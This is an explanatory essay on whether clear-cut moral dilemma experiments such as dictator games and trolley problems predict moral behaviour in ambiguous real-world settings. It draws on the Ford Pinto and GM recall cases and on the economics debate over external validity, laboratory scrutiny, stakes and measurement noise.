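# Do clear-cut moral dilemma experiments predict behaviour in ambiguous settings?

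## What it means for a moral dilemma experiment to predict behaviour

In a moral dilemma experiment, researchers give people a choice with moral stakes and record what they choose. Psychologists and economists have run these experiments for decades, mostly with a few standard tasks, and researchers now give similar tasks to AI models. The moral issue is usually obvious, because researchers tell participants who stands to lose and how each option will affect them. People seldom have that information in ordinary life, so how far the experiments predict behaviour outside them is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what "predict" means.

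An experimenter might ask participants to imagine that they decide which cars their company recalls. One small model has a fuel tank that tears open when another car hits it from behind at about 30 miles an hour, and people will burn to death if nobody acts. A part costing $11 a car would protect the tank. The participants must choose whether to recall the model or leave it on the road.

Dennis Gioia faced much the same decision at work, but the information reached him gradually. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Gioia (2013) recalls becoming Ford's field recall coordinator in 1973 and inheriting about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them about safety. Reports of Ford Pintos "lighting up" after rear-end collisions came in slowly, and there were very few. He looked for a high number of cases or a directly traceable cause before he called anything a problem, and the Pinto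 file had neither. He did not know that Ford had crash-tested 11 cars before production and that 8 had suffered potentially catastrophic tank ruptures. Then he saw a burned-out Pinto at a company depot, felt immediate revulsion, and recommended the case for a departmental review. Gioia and everyone else at the review voted against a recall. The crash tests later came to light inside Ford. His office compared the Pinto with rival small cars and found it was the worst of them, but not by much, and he again voted against a recall.

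Gioia had strong views about irresponsible business when he joined Ford, so a lack of principles is not the obvious explanation for his vote. He later taught the case to MBA students, who were given the facts in order and were often incredulous or angry at how he had voted. His account is one man's recollection of a decision he has reason to want to explain, so it cannot establish that ambiguity caused the votes.

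The experimenter's question about the car is a clear-cut dilemma, a test in which the moral issue, the options and their consequences are all explicit. Gioia worked in an ambiguous setting, one where it is unclear what will happen, which norm applies, who is responsible, or whether there is a moral issue at all. The wreck at the depot was a moral cue, a feature of a situation that alerts someone that they face a moral choice.

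A clear-cut dilemma can still be hard to decide. A mother hiding from soldiers, who must smother her crying baby or let the soldiers find and kill the whole group, faces a clear but terribly hard choice. The Pinto decision may have been fairly easy for anyone who had all the facts, but hard to recognise without them. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane's *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes genuine dilemmas, where there is a strong moral reason against every option and a decent person ought to feel torn, from trivial trade-offs. In its example of a trivial trade-off, someone on the way to meet a friend for coffee sees a child collapse in the street. Stopping to help breaks a promise, but nobody would agonise over it. Psychologists use "dilemma" loosely for both kinds of choice.

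### The two standard instruments

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, money, say $10, and lets that person alone decide how much to pass to a stranger. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, so economists use the size of the gift as a measure of generosity. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, cites an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the money.

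A sacrificial dilemma is a choice between letting several people come to harm and actively harming fewer. The trolley problem is the best-known case. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. Psychologists later turned her thought experiment into a questionnaire. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% endorsed diverting the trolley onto a side track where it would kill one worker. Support fell to 72% when the worker's body would stop the trolley, and to 51% when saving the five meant pushing a large man off a footbridge.

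People disagree about the right answer, so these percentages are not morality scores. Foot thought it was clear that the driver should steer towards the one man. She wanted to explain why most of us would still be appalled if a judge framed an innocent man to save five hostages from a mob. Conway, in *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?*, notes that people with psychopathic traits accept sacrificial harm more readily than others do, which is a problem for reading a "yes" as concern for the greater number. For sacrificial dilemmas, then, a prediction is about which option people will take, not whether that option is the moral one.

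Conway and Guy Kahane also dispute how often such choices come up outside the laboratory. Conway sees them wherever someone harms a few for a wider benefit, as when police use force or a judge sentences a dangerous offender. In his reply, Kahane cites an analysis of 100,000 real-life dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and says that few even remotely resemble trolley cases. The two claims are compatible, because Conway is describing situations that share a structure, while Kahane is relying on the problems people report. The forum also leaves out situations in which nobody noticed a moral question, since people post only after they have noticed one.

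It is similarly hard to say which real-world settings the dictator game should generalise to. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, argue that this difficulty has hurt research on such games. They reviewed the papers in the top five economics journals that used the games, looking for real-world settings that the researchers had linked to them.

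### Four kinds of ambiguity

The consequences of an action may be unclear. Foot stipulated that the tram would kill anyone on the track it entered, but wrote that in real life the death of the man on the track would hardly ever be certain, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. Gioia faced similar uncertainty because he had only a few fire reports, which could have pointed to a defective tank or to a handful of unlucky crashes.

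It may also be unclear which norm applies. In the taking game, a variant of the dictator game, the money starts with the other player and the dictator decides how much to take, but the possible final divisions are the same as in the ordinary game. When Flage pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions, the other player ended up with about 35.5% of the money in the taking version and 27.5% in the giving version. People seem to follow a norm against taking what belongs to someone else more closely than a norm of sharing, although Flage also mentions dislike of losses and a preference for leaving things as they are. In the laboratory the experimenter decides whose money it is, but when one business partner draws the larger part of a joint profit, the two may well disagree about whether that is taking or declining to share. At Ford, Gioia's office had only its own recall criteria and the record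 of rival cars to go by, because the federal fuel-tank standard, proposed in 1968, did not come into force until 1976.

Responsibility was unclear at General Motors, where a faulty ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt could slip out of the "run" position and disable the airbags. The failure to fix it allegedly led to at least 13 deaths, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). GM asked Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why the recall had taken so long, as he told the Senate Commerce Committee in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014). Valukas wrote that the switch had "passed through an astonishing number of committees" and that he had great difficulty identifying any actual decision-maker. GM Authority (2014) quotes his description of the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and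 pointed outward at others. A committee member could have sincerely wanted the switch fixed and assumed that a colleague would do it.

Finally, people may not see that a moral issue is present. GM staff did not connect the switch with the airbags, and they treated the stalling engines as a matter of "customer convenience", according to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* Valukas concluded that the decision not to class the stalls as a safety issue directly affected how urgently people worked on them, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM's vocabulary probably contributed, since a 2008 presentation advised employees to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter", much as Ford's lawyers had steered Gioia's colleagues towards "condition" 35 years earlier. This account needs some caution, because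 GM commissioned the investigation and its employees had good reason to say afterwards that they had not understood. But if it is roughly right, an engineer who classed a stall as a convenience issue was not weighing money against lives. A clear-cut dilemma cannot reproduce her position, because posing it reveals that there is a moral issue.

The four kinds of ambiguity often occur together, as they did for Gioia. Experiments tend to add one at a time, and a finding about uncertain consequences may not hold when responsibility is unclear.

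### Level, rank and effect

A clear-cut test can make three kinds of prediction about moral behaviour elsewhere, and it can succeed at one and fail at another. It makes a good level prediction if it gives the right share of people who will behave morally elsewhere. It makes a good rank prediction if those who behave more morally in the test also do so elsewhere, whatever the overall share. It makes a good effect prediction if whatever raises or lowers moral behaviour in the test does the same elsewhere.

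Suppose that 100 people take a test and 70 act morally in it. Researchers then watch the same people in ordinary life, and again 70 act morally. The test predicted the overall level of moral behaviour perfectly. But if behaviour in the two settings is independent, only about 49 people (70% of 70) will act morally both times. About 21 of the 30 who failed the test will act morally in ordinary life, which is the same 70% as among those who passed, so a person's test result doesn't help predict how that person will act there.

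Now suppose that only 35 people act morally in the field, all of them among the 70 who passed. The test then overstates the rate of moral behaviour by a factor of two, but it still helps predict which people will do so, since half of those who passed act morally in the field and none of those who failed do.

| | Moral in both | Moral in test only | Moral in field only | Moral in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
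| Right level, useless ranking | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| Wrong level, informative ranking | 35 | 35 | 0 | 30 |

Researchers usually report rank prediction as a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together across people. A correlation of 0 means the measurements have no straight-line relation, and 1 means they have a perfect one. The correlation is 0 in the independent case and about 0.48 in the case with 35. When 70 people pass the test and 35 act morally in the field, 0.48 is the highest value possible, so a middling correlation can partly reflect the gap between those two numbers.

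Testing the three predictions requires different studies. Researchers can compare levels using separate groups of people, provided the groups are alike. To compare ranks, they have to observe the same people in both the test and the field. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez did this in *On the external validity of social preference games*, comparing participants' choices in several games with their behaviour in the field. To compare effects, researchers have to make the same change in both settings. If a promise of anonymity cuts moral behaviour from 70 to 50 in the test and from 35 to 25 in the field, the test predicts the direction of the effect correctly even though it gets both levels wrong.

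Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most laboratory studies in economics aim to find the direction of an effect, and that few experimental economists would expect its size to carry over outside the laboratory. They write the outcome as Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ), where X₁ is the factor the experimenter changes and the other Xs are everything else that matters. For the size to carry over, the influence of X₁ has to be separable from that of the other factors, and Y has to change linearly with X₁. The direction carries over under weaker conditions: Y must either always rise or always fall as X₁ increases, and differences in the other factors must not reverse the relationship.

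Awad and colleagues found the same order of acceptability for trolley dilemmas in every country, with the side track most acceptable and the footbridge least, though the percentages varied considerably between countries. The effect of the scenario therefore held across populations while the level of acceptance changed. But the participants were all volunteers on one website answering the same clear-cut questions, so the result is not evidence about ambiguous settings.

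Ambiguity is one of the "other factors" in Kessler and Vesterlund's formula, and it could in principle reverse an effect. For example, an audience might make people more generous in a dictator game, where it is clear who decides, but in a GM committee each extra person was also someone else who could be held responsible. The complaint that clear-cut experiments overstate how morally people behave is strictly about levels, so it could be correct even if ranks and effects carry over well.

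### Hypothetical or real, clear or ambiguous

Most research on moral dilemmas collects judgements about imaginary situations, which Demaree-Cotton and Kahane call rather different from actually facing one. Hypothetical and real choices can differ, but whether a choice is hypothetical is a separate question from whether it is ambiguous. A trolley question and a dictator game played for cash are both clear-cut, although only the game involves a real choice. Gioia's job was real and ambiguous, and a researcher could create a hypothetical but ambiguous task by giving someone an invented in-tray with three thin reports of burning cars among a hundred other files.

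Studies often change the stakes and the ambiguity at once. Comparing trolley answers with conduct at work, for example, means moving from imagined to real stakes and from stated to unstated facts. Other things usually change too. Awad and colleagues asked what a man in a picture should do, so their participants were judging somebody else. Those participants also had only two options, whereas people at work can take a series of steps that alter the situation, as Demaree-Cotton and Kahane observe of real life generally. Gioia could have asked for more data or looked for old crash tests. To isolate the effect of ambiguity, a researcher has to keep the stakes, the people and the available actions the same and change only how much information the participants have.

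## The case that clear-cut experiments overstate morality

The best-known argument that experiments make people look too moral comes from the economists Steven Levitt and John List. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007), they accept that people care about others and want to do the right thing, concerns that economists call social preferences. But they argue that these concerns influence behaviour more in laboratories than in many real markets, so anyone who expects the laboratory rate of sharing to hold elsewhere will overestimate how much people share. This objection applies mainly to level predictions, though it also weakens rank predictions somewhat.

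### A moral term and a wealth term

Levitt and List treat a choice as a trade-off between a moral payoff and money:

Uᵢ(a, v, n, s) = Mᵢ(a, v, n, s) + Wᵢ(a, v)

U is the overall satisfaction, or utility, that person i gets from action a. W is the part that comes from wealth, and M is the moral part, which is negative if the person feels the action is wrong. M becomes more negative as the action does more harm to others, as the norm or law against it (n) gets stronger, and as the person comes under more scrutiny (s). The money at stake, v, affects both parts, because with larger stakes the person can usually gain more and do more harm. Levitt and List generally expect wealth to matter relatively more as stakes rise, but they allow for exceptions. Where a choice has no moral side, such as picking a stock fund or a bond fund, M drops out of the equation and the person chooses based on W alone.

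A made-up example shows how the same person can share in the laboratory but not outside it. Ana has $10 and can keep it all or give a stranger $3. Each dollar she keeps gives her one unit of utility. Keeping everything feels wrong to her, which takes away 2 units when nobody is watching and another 3 when an experimenter is. Giving $3 brings no such loss.

| | Wealth term | Moral term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
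| Laboratory: keep $10 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Laboratory: give $3 | 7 | 0 | **7** |
| Outside: keep $10 | 10 | −2 | **8** |
| Outside: give $3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Ana has the same principles in both places. She still feels bad about keeping the money outside the laboratory, but the moral cost she feels there is less than $3, so she keeps it. Ben feels a moral cost of $4 even when nobody is watching, so he shares in both places. He and Ana look equally generous in the laboratory, and the experimenter can't tell which of them will share outside.

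### What the laboratory adds

Levitt and List stress scrutiny most. Participants know that researchers are recording their choices and will study them. In an earlier experiment by List, buyers offered sports-card dealers different prices, and the dealers chose the quality of the card to hand over. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, as if returning a favour. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show who did not know they were being studied. When these dealers thought that a buyer couldn't have the card graded, or was unlikely to come back, the quality of the card was barely related to the price.

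The dealers presumably knew how good their cards were in both places, but the buyers couldn't tell. The experiment therefore shows what dealers do when they can cheat without being caught, and isn't evidence about moral ambiguity. The same goes for a study of a British fruit farm that Levitt and List describe. Each worker's pay there depended on how they did relative to the others, so working hard hurt their colleagues. Workers took this into account only when colleagues could see how productive they were.

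Experimenters can also reduce scrutiny within the laboratory. In a dictator game by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, 22 of 48 dictators (46%) gave at least $3 out of $10 under normal conditions. When the experimenters could not find out who had given what, only 12 of 77 (16%) did. Levitt and List note that two other studies cast doubt on this result. They add that elaborate precautions to ensure secrecy might make participants think the experimenter expects them to behave badly.

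Even a dictator with complete privacy usually knows they are in an experiment. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer gave people who didn't know they were being studied a believable windfall and a chance to split it with a stranger. Nobody gave the stranger anything, according to the abstract on Decision Science News. The commentary *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* gives the figure as zero out of 60, but warns against making too much of one study of one population. Without the experimental setup, people may also not have realised they had a decision to make, in which case the lack of scrutiny doesn't fully explain the result.

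Other results suggest that scrutiny does not fully explain giving. In *Giving Dictator Games*, Koch and Normann (2006) ran a dictator game in which the recipients did not know where the money came from or that they were part of an experiment. Some dictators still gave, and Koch and Normann concluded that these dictators' motives were purely internal.

Another problem is that a laboratory game may bring to mind a norm that would not occur to people elsewhere. Levitt and List cite a study in which cooperation varied greatly depending on whether the experimenters called the same game "Community" or "Wall Street". In another study, researchers asked members of the Orma, a people in Kenya, to play a public goods game, where each player decides how much to pay into a common pot. The Orma saw that it resembled the *harambee*, a local collection for a road or a school, and gave generously. This problem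 does concern ambiguity, because a name or a familiar resemblance can settle which norm applies when that is unclear, and many everyday choices come with neither.

Levitt and List have weaker evidence on stakes and on who takes part. In one study, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20%, though the typical gift still rose from $4 to $20. Another study found no noticeable difference between $10 and $40. Volunteers may be unusually keen to help or to win approval. The card dealers who refused to come to the laboratory treated buyers somewhat worse at the show than those who came, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some comparisons suggest the opposite. Chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting and more trustworthy than students in a laboratory game, and students asked to play during class gave more than those who volunteered.

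Finally, laboratory tasks are short and offer few options. In one field experiment, workers who received an unexpectedly generous wage worked harder for a few hours, after which their effort was no different from anyone else's. An experiment that lasted an hour would have recorded only the initial increase. Edward Lazear and colleagues gave people the option of avoiding the dictator game. They concluded that most of those who share do so "without really wanting to", since many would even pay not to play. In ordinary life, people can often avoid being asked to give, for example by crossing the street before a beggar reaches them.

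This evidence shows only that laboratories can make people behave more morally than they would in settings where they are watched less, have more at stake or can more easily avoid the choice. Levitt and List themselves expect people to be more generous to family and close friends than to anonymous strangers in a laboratory.

### When dictators can also take

The range of options matters even when nobody can leave. In List (2007), *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, students at the University of Maryland each received $5, and the dictators received another $5. In the ordinary game, dictators could share the extra $5 with a partner in another room. In a second version, they could also take $1 from their partner, and in a third, up to $5. A fourth version had the same options as the third, but both players first earned their money by spending half an hour on a charity's mailings.

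| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Only 24 people played the ordinary game, but their rate of giving is close to the 64% in the meta-analysis that Flage cites. The rate fell by half when dictators could also take $1. This is puzzling because someone who would rather give $1 than nothing could still do so. If dictators gave out of a fixed concern for how much the other person ended up with, the extra option should have made little difference.

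List extended a design by Nicholas Bardsley in which dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that the option to take could reverse people's generosity, and suggested that giving in these games may be an artefact of the experiment.

List's explanation is that the setup of the ordinary game strongly suggests that dictators should give. Someone in authority hands them money and asks whether they would like to share it, and giving nothing is the most selfish option. When they can also take money from the other player, giving nothing looks fairly decent. Alternatively, permission to take may make dictators feel entitled to the whole sum.

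The taking game in Flage's meta-analysis changed only who held the money at the start, whereas List added new ways to divide it, all of them worse for the partner.

When the players had earned their money, almost no dictators gave any away, but only 13 of 47 took anything, and 66% neither gave nor took. A norm against taking somebody's wages therefore had a strong effect, and the results don't show that people are selfish whenever they get the chance. A researcher who counted only gifts would have ranked this group as the least moral of the four and missed that most of them left the other player's money alone.

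Each version was clear-cut because the dictators knew exactly what every option would do, so ambiguity about consequences can't explain the fall in giving. But List thinks participants use the details of a game to work out which norm applies. If so, a menu that contains only gifts is itself a fairly obvious moral cue.

### One donation and four answers

People who are suggestible about $5 might be steadier when a life is at stake. In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) offered 697 participants at the University of Bonn a choice between cash for themselves and a €350 donation to a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. The donation would pay to treat five patients, which the researchers calculated would save one life on average. They explained the disease, the treatment and the calculation in detail before anyone chose. The choices were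 real, although the researchers carried out only those of one randomly drawn pair in each session.

Some participants made a single choice between €100 and the donation. Others chose between the donation and each of 21 cash amounts, from €0 to €200 in steps of €10. They knew that if they were selected in the draw, one randomly chosen decision from their list would count.

The researchers also varied how visible the choices were. In the low-visibility groups, somebody who knew nothing about the choices handed out the payments in envelopes, so not even the experimenters could link a choice to a person. In the high-visibility groups, participants knew beforehand that they would have to read their choice aloud to a committee of three, who would rate how prosocial it was. The table shows the share who chose the donation over €100.

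| | Low visibility | High visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| List of amounts | 48.3% | 71.9% |

Visibility raised the share by almost 24 percentage points among people with the list. Among people with the single question, it rose by less than 4 points, which could easily be chance. In private, people looked less moral with the list than with the single question, and in public they looked more moral. Neither of these gaps between the methods is conclusive, because chance alone would produce one that large about one time in 15 if the method made no difference. The evidence that visibility matters more with a list is considerably stronger.

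An earlier version of the paper, *Eliciting Moral Preferences* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2022), explains the reversal with an example about volunteering. Alex cares enough about tutoring poor children to travel up to 39 minutes for it, and Bob would travel up to 27. Bob would also travel another 6 minutes to look as caring as Alex. If a recruiter asks them both to tutor at a school 30 minutes away, both agree, because the trip is only 3 minutes over Bob's limit.

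Suppose instead that recruiters ask about that school and one 40 minutes away at the same time. Alex agrees to the longer trip for the sake of his image, but it is too far for Bob. Agreeing only to the nearer school would no longer make Bob look like Alex, so he turns down both. A list can therefore reduce moral behaviour when people care only a little about their image.

A random draw has the opposite effect. Suppose there are four schools, 10, 30, 40 and 50 minutes away, and the organisation assigns each volunteer at random to one of the schools they have accepted. If Bob accepts all four, his average trip is 32.5 minutes. That is 5.5 minutes more than he would travel for the children's sake, but the benefit to his image just makes up for it. He therefore accepts all four, even though the farthest is nearly twice as far as he would go for the children.

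In the same way, a participant in Bonn who refused every amount up to €200 would give up only €100 on average if the draw picked them. In private, 26.4% refused every amount, compared with 43.8% in front of the committee. An observer who saw only the second group might conclude that more than two in five people think no price is high enough for a life. Bénabou and colleagues compared the two methods again with 366 other people, using a voucher for the university shop. This time the methods gave similar results, which suggests that they differ when a choice reflects on the person making it.

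Ambiguity plays no part in these results, because all four groups knew what the donation would do. But the results make it harder to compare behaviour in a clear-cut test with behaviour elsewhere. The share of people who will give up €100 to save a life ranges from 48% to 72%, depending on the method and the audience, and there is no obvious reason to treat any one of those figures as the rate for clear-cut tests.

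### Noticing that there is a moral choice

Most of the arguments so far would hold even if every moral choice in ordinary life were easy to recognise. People would still behave worse when unobserved, and a dealer would still be tempted to pass off a poor card. Psychologists who study moral awareness add a reason specific to ambiguity, which is that people often don't notice that they face a moral choice.

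In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components. A person has to recognise that a situation raises a moral issue, judge what would be right, give that priority over other aims, and carry it through. A trolley question on paper mostly tests judgement. A dictator game for real money also tests whether people put their judgement ahead of their own interests. Neither tests whether people recognise a moral issue, because the experimenter has already identified it for them.

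In their 2004 article "Ethical Fading", Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick used that name for the process by which people lose sight of the moral side of a decision. They argued that people deceive themselves, helped by euphemisms and by small steps that each seem normal, and can then act against their principles while still thinking of themselves as ethical. The GM staff who filed stalling engines under "customer convenience" are a plausible example. If Tenbrunsel and Messick are right, strong principles don't offer much protection, because people apply them only to decisions that they think raise ethical questions.

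Levitt and List come close to this point when they discuss people who are generous in one setting and not in another. Perhaps there is no general trait of generosity, they write, or perhaps people see social preferences as relevant to one situation and irrelevant to the other. Their equation has no term for the second possibility, but it is easy to add one as an illustration:

U = p × M + W

Here p is the chance that the person sees the choice as a moral one at all. A clear-cut test sets p at or near 1. Suppose Ana is now at work, filling in an expenses form, and can keep $3 that ought to go to a colleague. Her manager is watching as closely as the experimenter did, so the full moral cost of keeping the money is still $5. But the form is confusing, so there is only an even chance that she will see the $3 as someone else's (p = 0.5). The moral cost falls to 0.5 × $5 = $2.50, which is less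 than $3, so she keeps the money. She would hand it over only if p were above 0.6.

The multiplication best describes someone who vaguely suspects that something is wrong. Ana might instead notice the problem fully on some days and miss it on others, so that she would hand over the money about half the time. Either way, she behaves less morally than she did in the laboratory, even though the stakes, the scrutiny and her principles are the same.

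Differences in p would also weaken rank predictions. Two people who care equally about fairness will do equally well in a clear-cut test, even if one notices every questionable expense and the other hardly any. Effect predictions could fail too, since a stronger norm against keeping the money has no effect on someone who doesn't realise it applies.

The other kinds of ambiguity fit into the original equation, without p. Ana may feel a smaller moral cost if she knows that she faces a moral choice but isn't sure that keeping the money would hurt anyone. The same could happen if she isn't sure what the rule is or whether the decision is hers. Experiments on moral wiggle room, meaning uncertainty that lets people act selfishly without seeming or feeling selfish, test this more directly.

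In practice, p probably isn't independent of the rest of the equation. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) describes a psychological theory in which people who pay attention to themselves try harder to live up to their standards, but shift their attention elsewhere if that would mean giving up too much. Ana might then be less likely to notice a problem when $3,000 is at stake than when $3 is. That would make the laboratory's small stakes more misleading than Levitt and List suppose, because higher stakes would both increase the temptation and make the moral issue harder to see. But a large sum is also more conspicuous, and people may look more carefully at a form when it involves more money.

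## The case that clear-cut experiments measure a real moral disposition

The economist Colin Camerer answered Levitt and List in "The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics", a chapter in the *Handbook of Experimental Economic Methodology*. Camerer accepts that people behave differently when the rules, the money or the audience change. He thinks experiments exist to study these effects, and that the critics have little evidence that laboratory results are misleading.

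### What an experiment is for

Camerer distinguishes a policy view of experiments from a science view. On the policy view, a good study gives a good guess about how a policy will work in a particular place. On the science view, which he attributes to most experimenters, every study, whether in a laboratory or a market, adds evidence about how people behave in general. In a passage that Kessler and Vesterlund quote, he writes that if the goal is general principles, whether laboratory results generalise to the field is "both irrelevant and often unknowable and distracting".

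Camerer gives the example of students who trade currencies in an experiment. They don't have to trade like professionals on a real trading floor for the experiment to be sound, as long as the difference between students and professionals is about as large in the laboratory as in the market. Similarly, Camerer thinks it was never reasonable to compare gifts in a dictator game with the share of their earnings that people give to charity. List's own results support this view, since almost no dictators gave anything once they had worked for the money.

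Camerer also argues that most of the features of laboratory experiments that Levitt and List criticise are optional. Ethics rules usually require experimenters to tell participants they are in a study, but nothing forces them to use students, small sums or abstract instructions. Field experiments have peculiarities too, so results from a sports-card show may not hold in other markets. Camerer therefore sees no reason to presume that laboratory results in particular will fail to carry over, which puts the burden of proof on the critics.

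*Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), a student term paper from Humboldt University in Berlin, reports Camerer's count of how often laboratory and field results have disagreed. Besides List's study of card dealers, Camerer found six studies that matched the two settings closely, and only one clearly showed a difference. Among looser comparisons, more than 20 agreed and two disagreed. The term paper objects that one failure in six is reason enough for caution. It also objects that Camerer counted some results as agreeing because nobody had shown a statistically significant difference, which is weak evidence when a study is small.

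Camerer reanalysed List's data on card dealers and found no reliable difference between the laboratory and the show in how strongly dealers from outside the area responded to a higher price. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, reply that he discarded hundreds of observations and used unusual statistical tests. But both sides accept that dealers handed over worse cards at the show for the same price, so the laboratory results overstated card quality even if Camerer is right about the response to price.

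The features of a laboratory are also not always easy to relax. Al-Ubaydli and List describe a study by Slonim and colleagues, who invited 892 economics students to sign up for an experiment. Students who did volunteer work more often were more likely to take part. Camerer suggests paying people more to attend, recruiting groups in which nearly everyone agrees to take part, or correcting for the difference statistically. Al-Ubaydli and List doubt that these remedies would work in many of the settings that economists study.

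List himself has since defended laboratory experiments, arguing in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026) that they estimate different quantities from field experiments, so a gap between the two doesn't show that either is wrong. This is a weaker defence than Camerer's, because it allows the gap to be large.

### If only the direction carries over

Kessler and Vesterlund think Camerer goes too far in calling generalisation irrelevant, because a general principle has to hold somewhere besides the laboratory. They say that an experimenter who expects an effect to change sign outside the laboratory should not have run the experiment. They require only that the direction of the effect carry over, which they call qualitative external validity. Levitt and List largely agree that the direction does carry over.

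Kessler and Vesterlund themselves describe some of the exceptions. In an all-pay charity auction, everyone, including the losers, pays what they bid, and the money goes to the charity. Theory and laboratory experiments indicated that this would raise more than other ways of collecting money. In the field it raised less, because many potential donors stayed away. The laboratory experiments were designed on the assumption that everyone would bid.

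Another reversal came from a difference in timing. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it. Sealed bids brought in more money than Dutch auctions in laboratory experiments, but less in a field study. The price had fallen by about 1% or 2% of its maximum every second in the laboratory, but by about 5% a day in the field. When other researchers slowed the clock in a laboratory, they got the field result. Kessler and Vesterlund conclude that the original experiments had left out something important, and that the laboratory method was not to blame. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't help someone who has only the first experiment and doesn't know what is missing from it.

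In one of their examples, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund studied whether people give more when they can see what an earlier donor gave. Seeing the earlier gift raised contributions when people were unsure how valuable the cause was, presumably because they took a large gift as a sign of quality. It did not raise contributions when they knew the cause's value. An experimenter who had tested only the version with a known value would have concluded that earlier gifts don't matter.

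Surveys can also get the direction of a real-life effect wrong. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) finds that this can happen, though not inevitably, when people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, such as two political candidates. Listing the features draws attention to each of them, much as a clear-cut dilemma draws attention to the moral issue.

Small effects are the most likely to reverse when the experimental design changes. List cites a project by Huber and colleagues, who randomly assigned thousands of people to different experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. The variation between designs was about 1.6 times the average sampling error. As a hypothetical example, if an effect averages 0.1 across designs with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the variation follows a normal curve, about 27% of designs will have an effect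 in the opposite direction. If the average is 0.3 with the same standard deviation, only about 3% will.

If clear-cut experiments predict only the direction of an effect, it is still reasonable to expect people to give less when nobody can trace their choices, and to take less from someone who has earned the money. But there would be no basis for saying that roughly two-thirds of people share, or that an audience matters more than the stakes, because the latter claim compares the sizes of two effects.

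People have moral dispositions to different degrees, so if experiments measure such a disposition, they should predict how people will rank on it in other settings. Otherwise there would be no basis for saying that someone who gives generously in a dictator game will be a generous colleague. Kessler and Vesterlund are sceptical of such predictions. They write that hoping to predict all of someone's charity from one estimate is like hoping to predict their demand for every product from their demand for one.

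### Noise in a single choice

People who think these experiments measure a real moral disposition can reply that a single choice is a poor measure of it. A player who would usually give $3 in a dictator game might give $5 after good news, or nothing after misreading the instructions. Behaviour outside the laboratory varies for similar reasons, so even a strong link between how people usually act in the two settings will look weak if researchers observe only one choice in each.

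The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation between people that reflects lasting differences between them. The rest is noise. A formula by the psychologist Charles Spearman, which Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, restates, gives the effect of noise on a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of field measure)

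If the true correlation is 0.5, the test's reliability is 0.5 and the field measure's reliability is 0.3, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.19. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.39.

Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging many choices by the same person. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, while the person's lasting tendency remains. If a single choice has reliability r, the average of k choices has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The table applies this formula to the same example.

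| Choices averaged in each setting | Reliability of test | Reliability of field measure | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Averaging only the test choices helps much less. With ten choices in the test and one in the field, the observed correlation is only 0.26.

This kind of noise seems to affect dictator games. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) measured how much people expect AI systems and other people to choose as they themselves would. The estimated link between participants' own choices and their predictions became stronger when the researchers corrected for noise in each dictator choice using the same participant's other dictator choices.

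However, the formula is easy to abuse. An observed correlation of 0.1 becomes 1 if someone assumes that both measures have a reliability of 0.1. Defenders therefore have to measure reliability, for instance by testing people twice. Moss also warns that the usual methods handle the uncertainty of corrected correlations badly in small samples.

Averaging also can't make up for something the test leaves out. A longer dictator game would measure more precisely how much someone cares about fairness, but it wouldn't measure how often they notice that fairness is at stake.

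### Six games with real stakes

In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) tested whether people are consistent from one moral choice to another. They analysed the choices of 548 people, mostly students, in two online sessions a week apart. One session had six games in which people could reach a better outcome only by doing something objectionable or breaking a rule. In the trolley game, a donation would save, on average, one person in India from tuberculosis. Participants could redirect it to another state, where the researchers would triple it and save three people. For some participants the choice was hypothetical, and for the others there was a 10% chance that the researchers would carry it out. There was no detectable difference between the two groups' choices.

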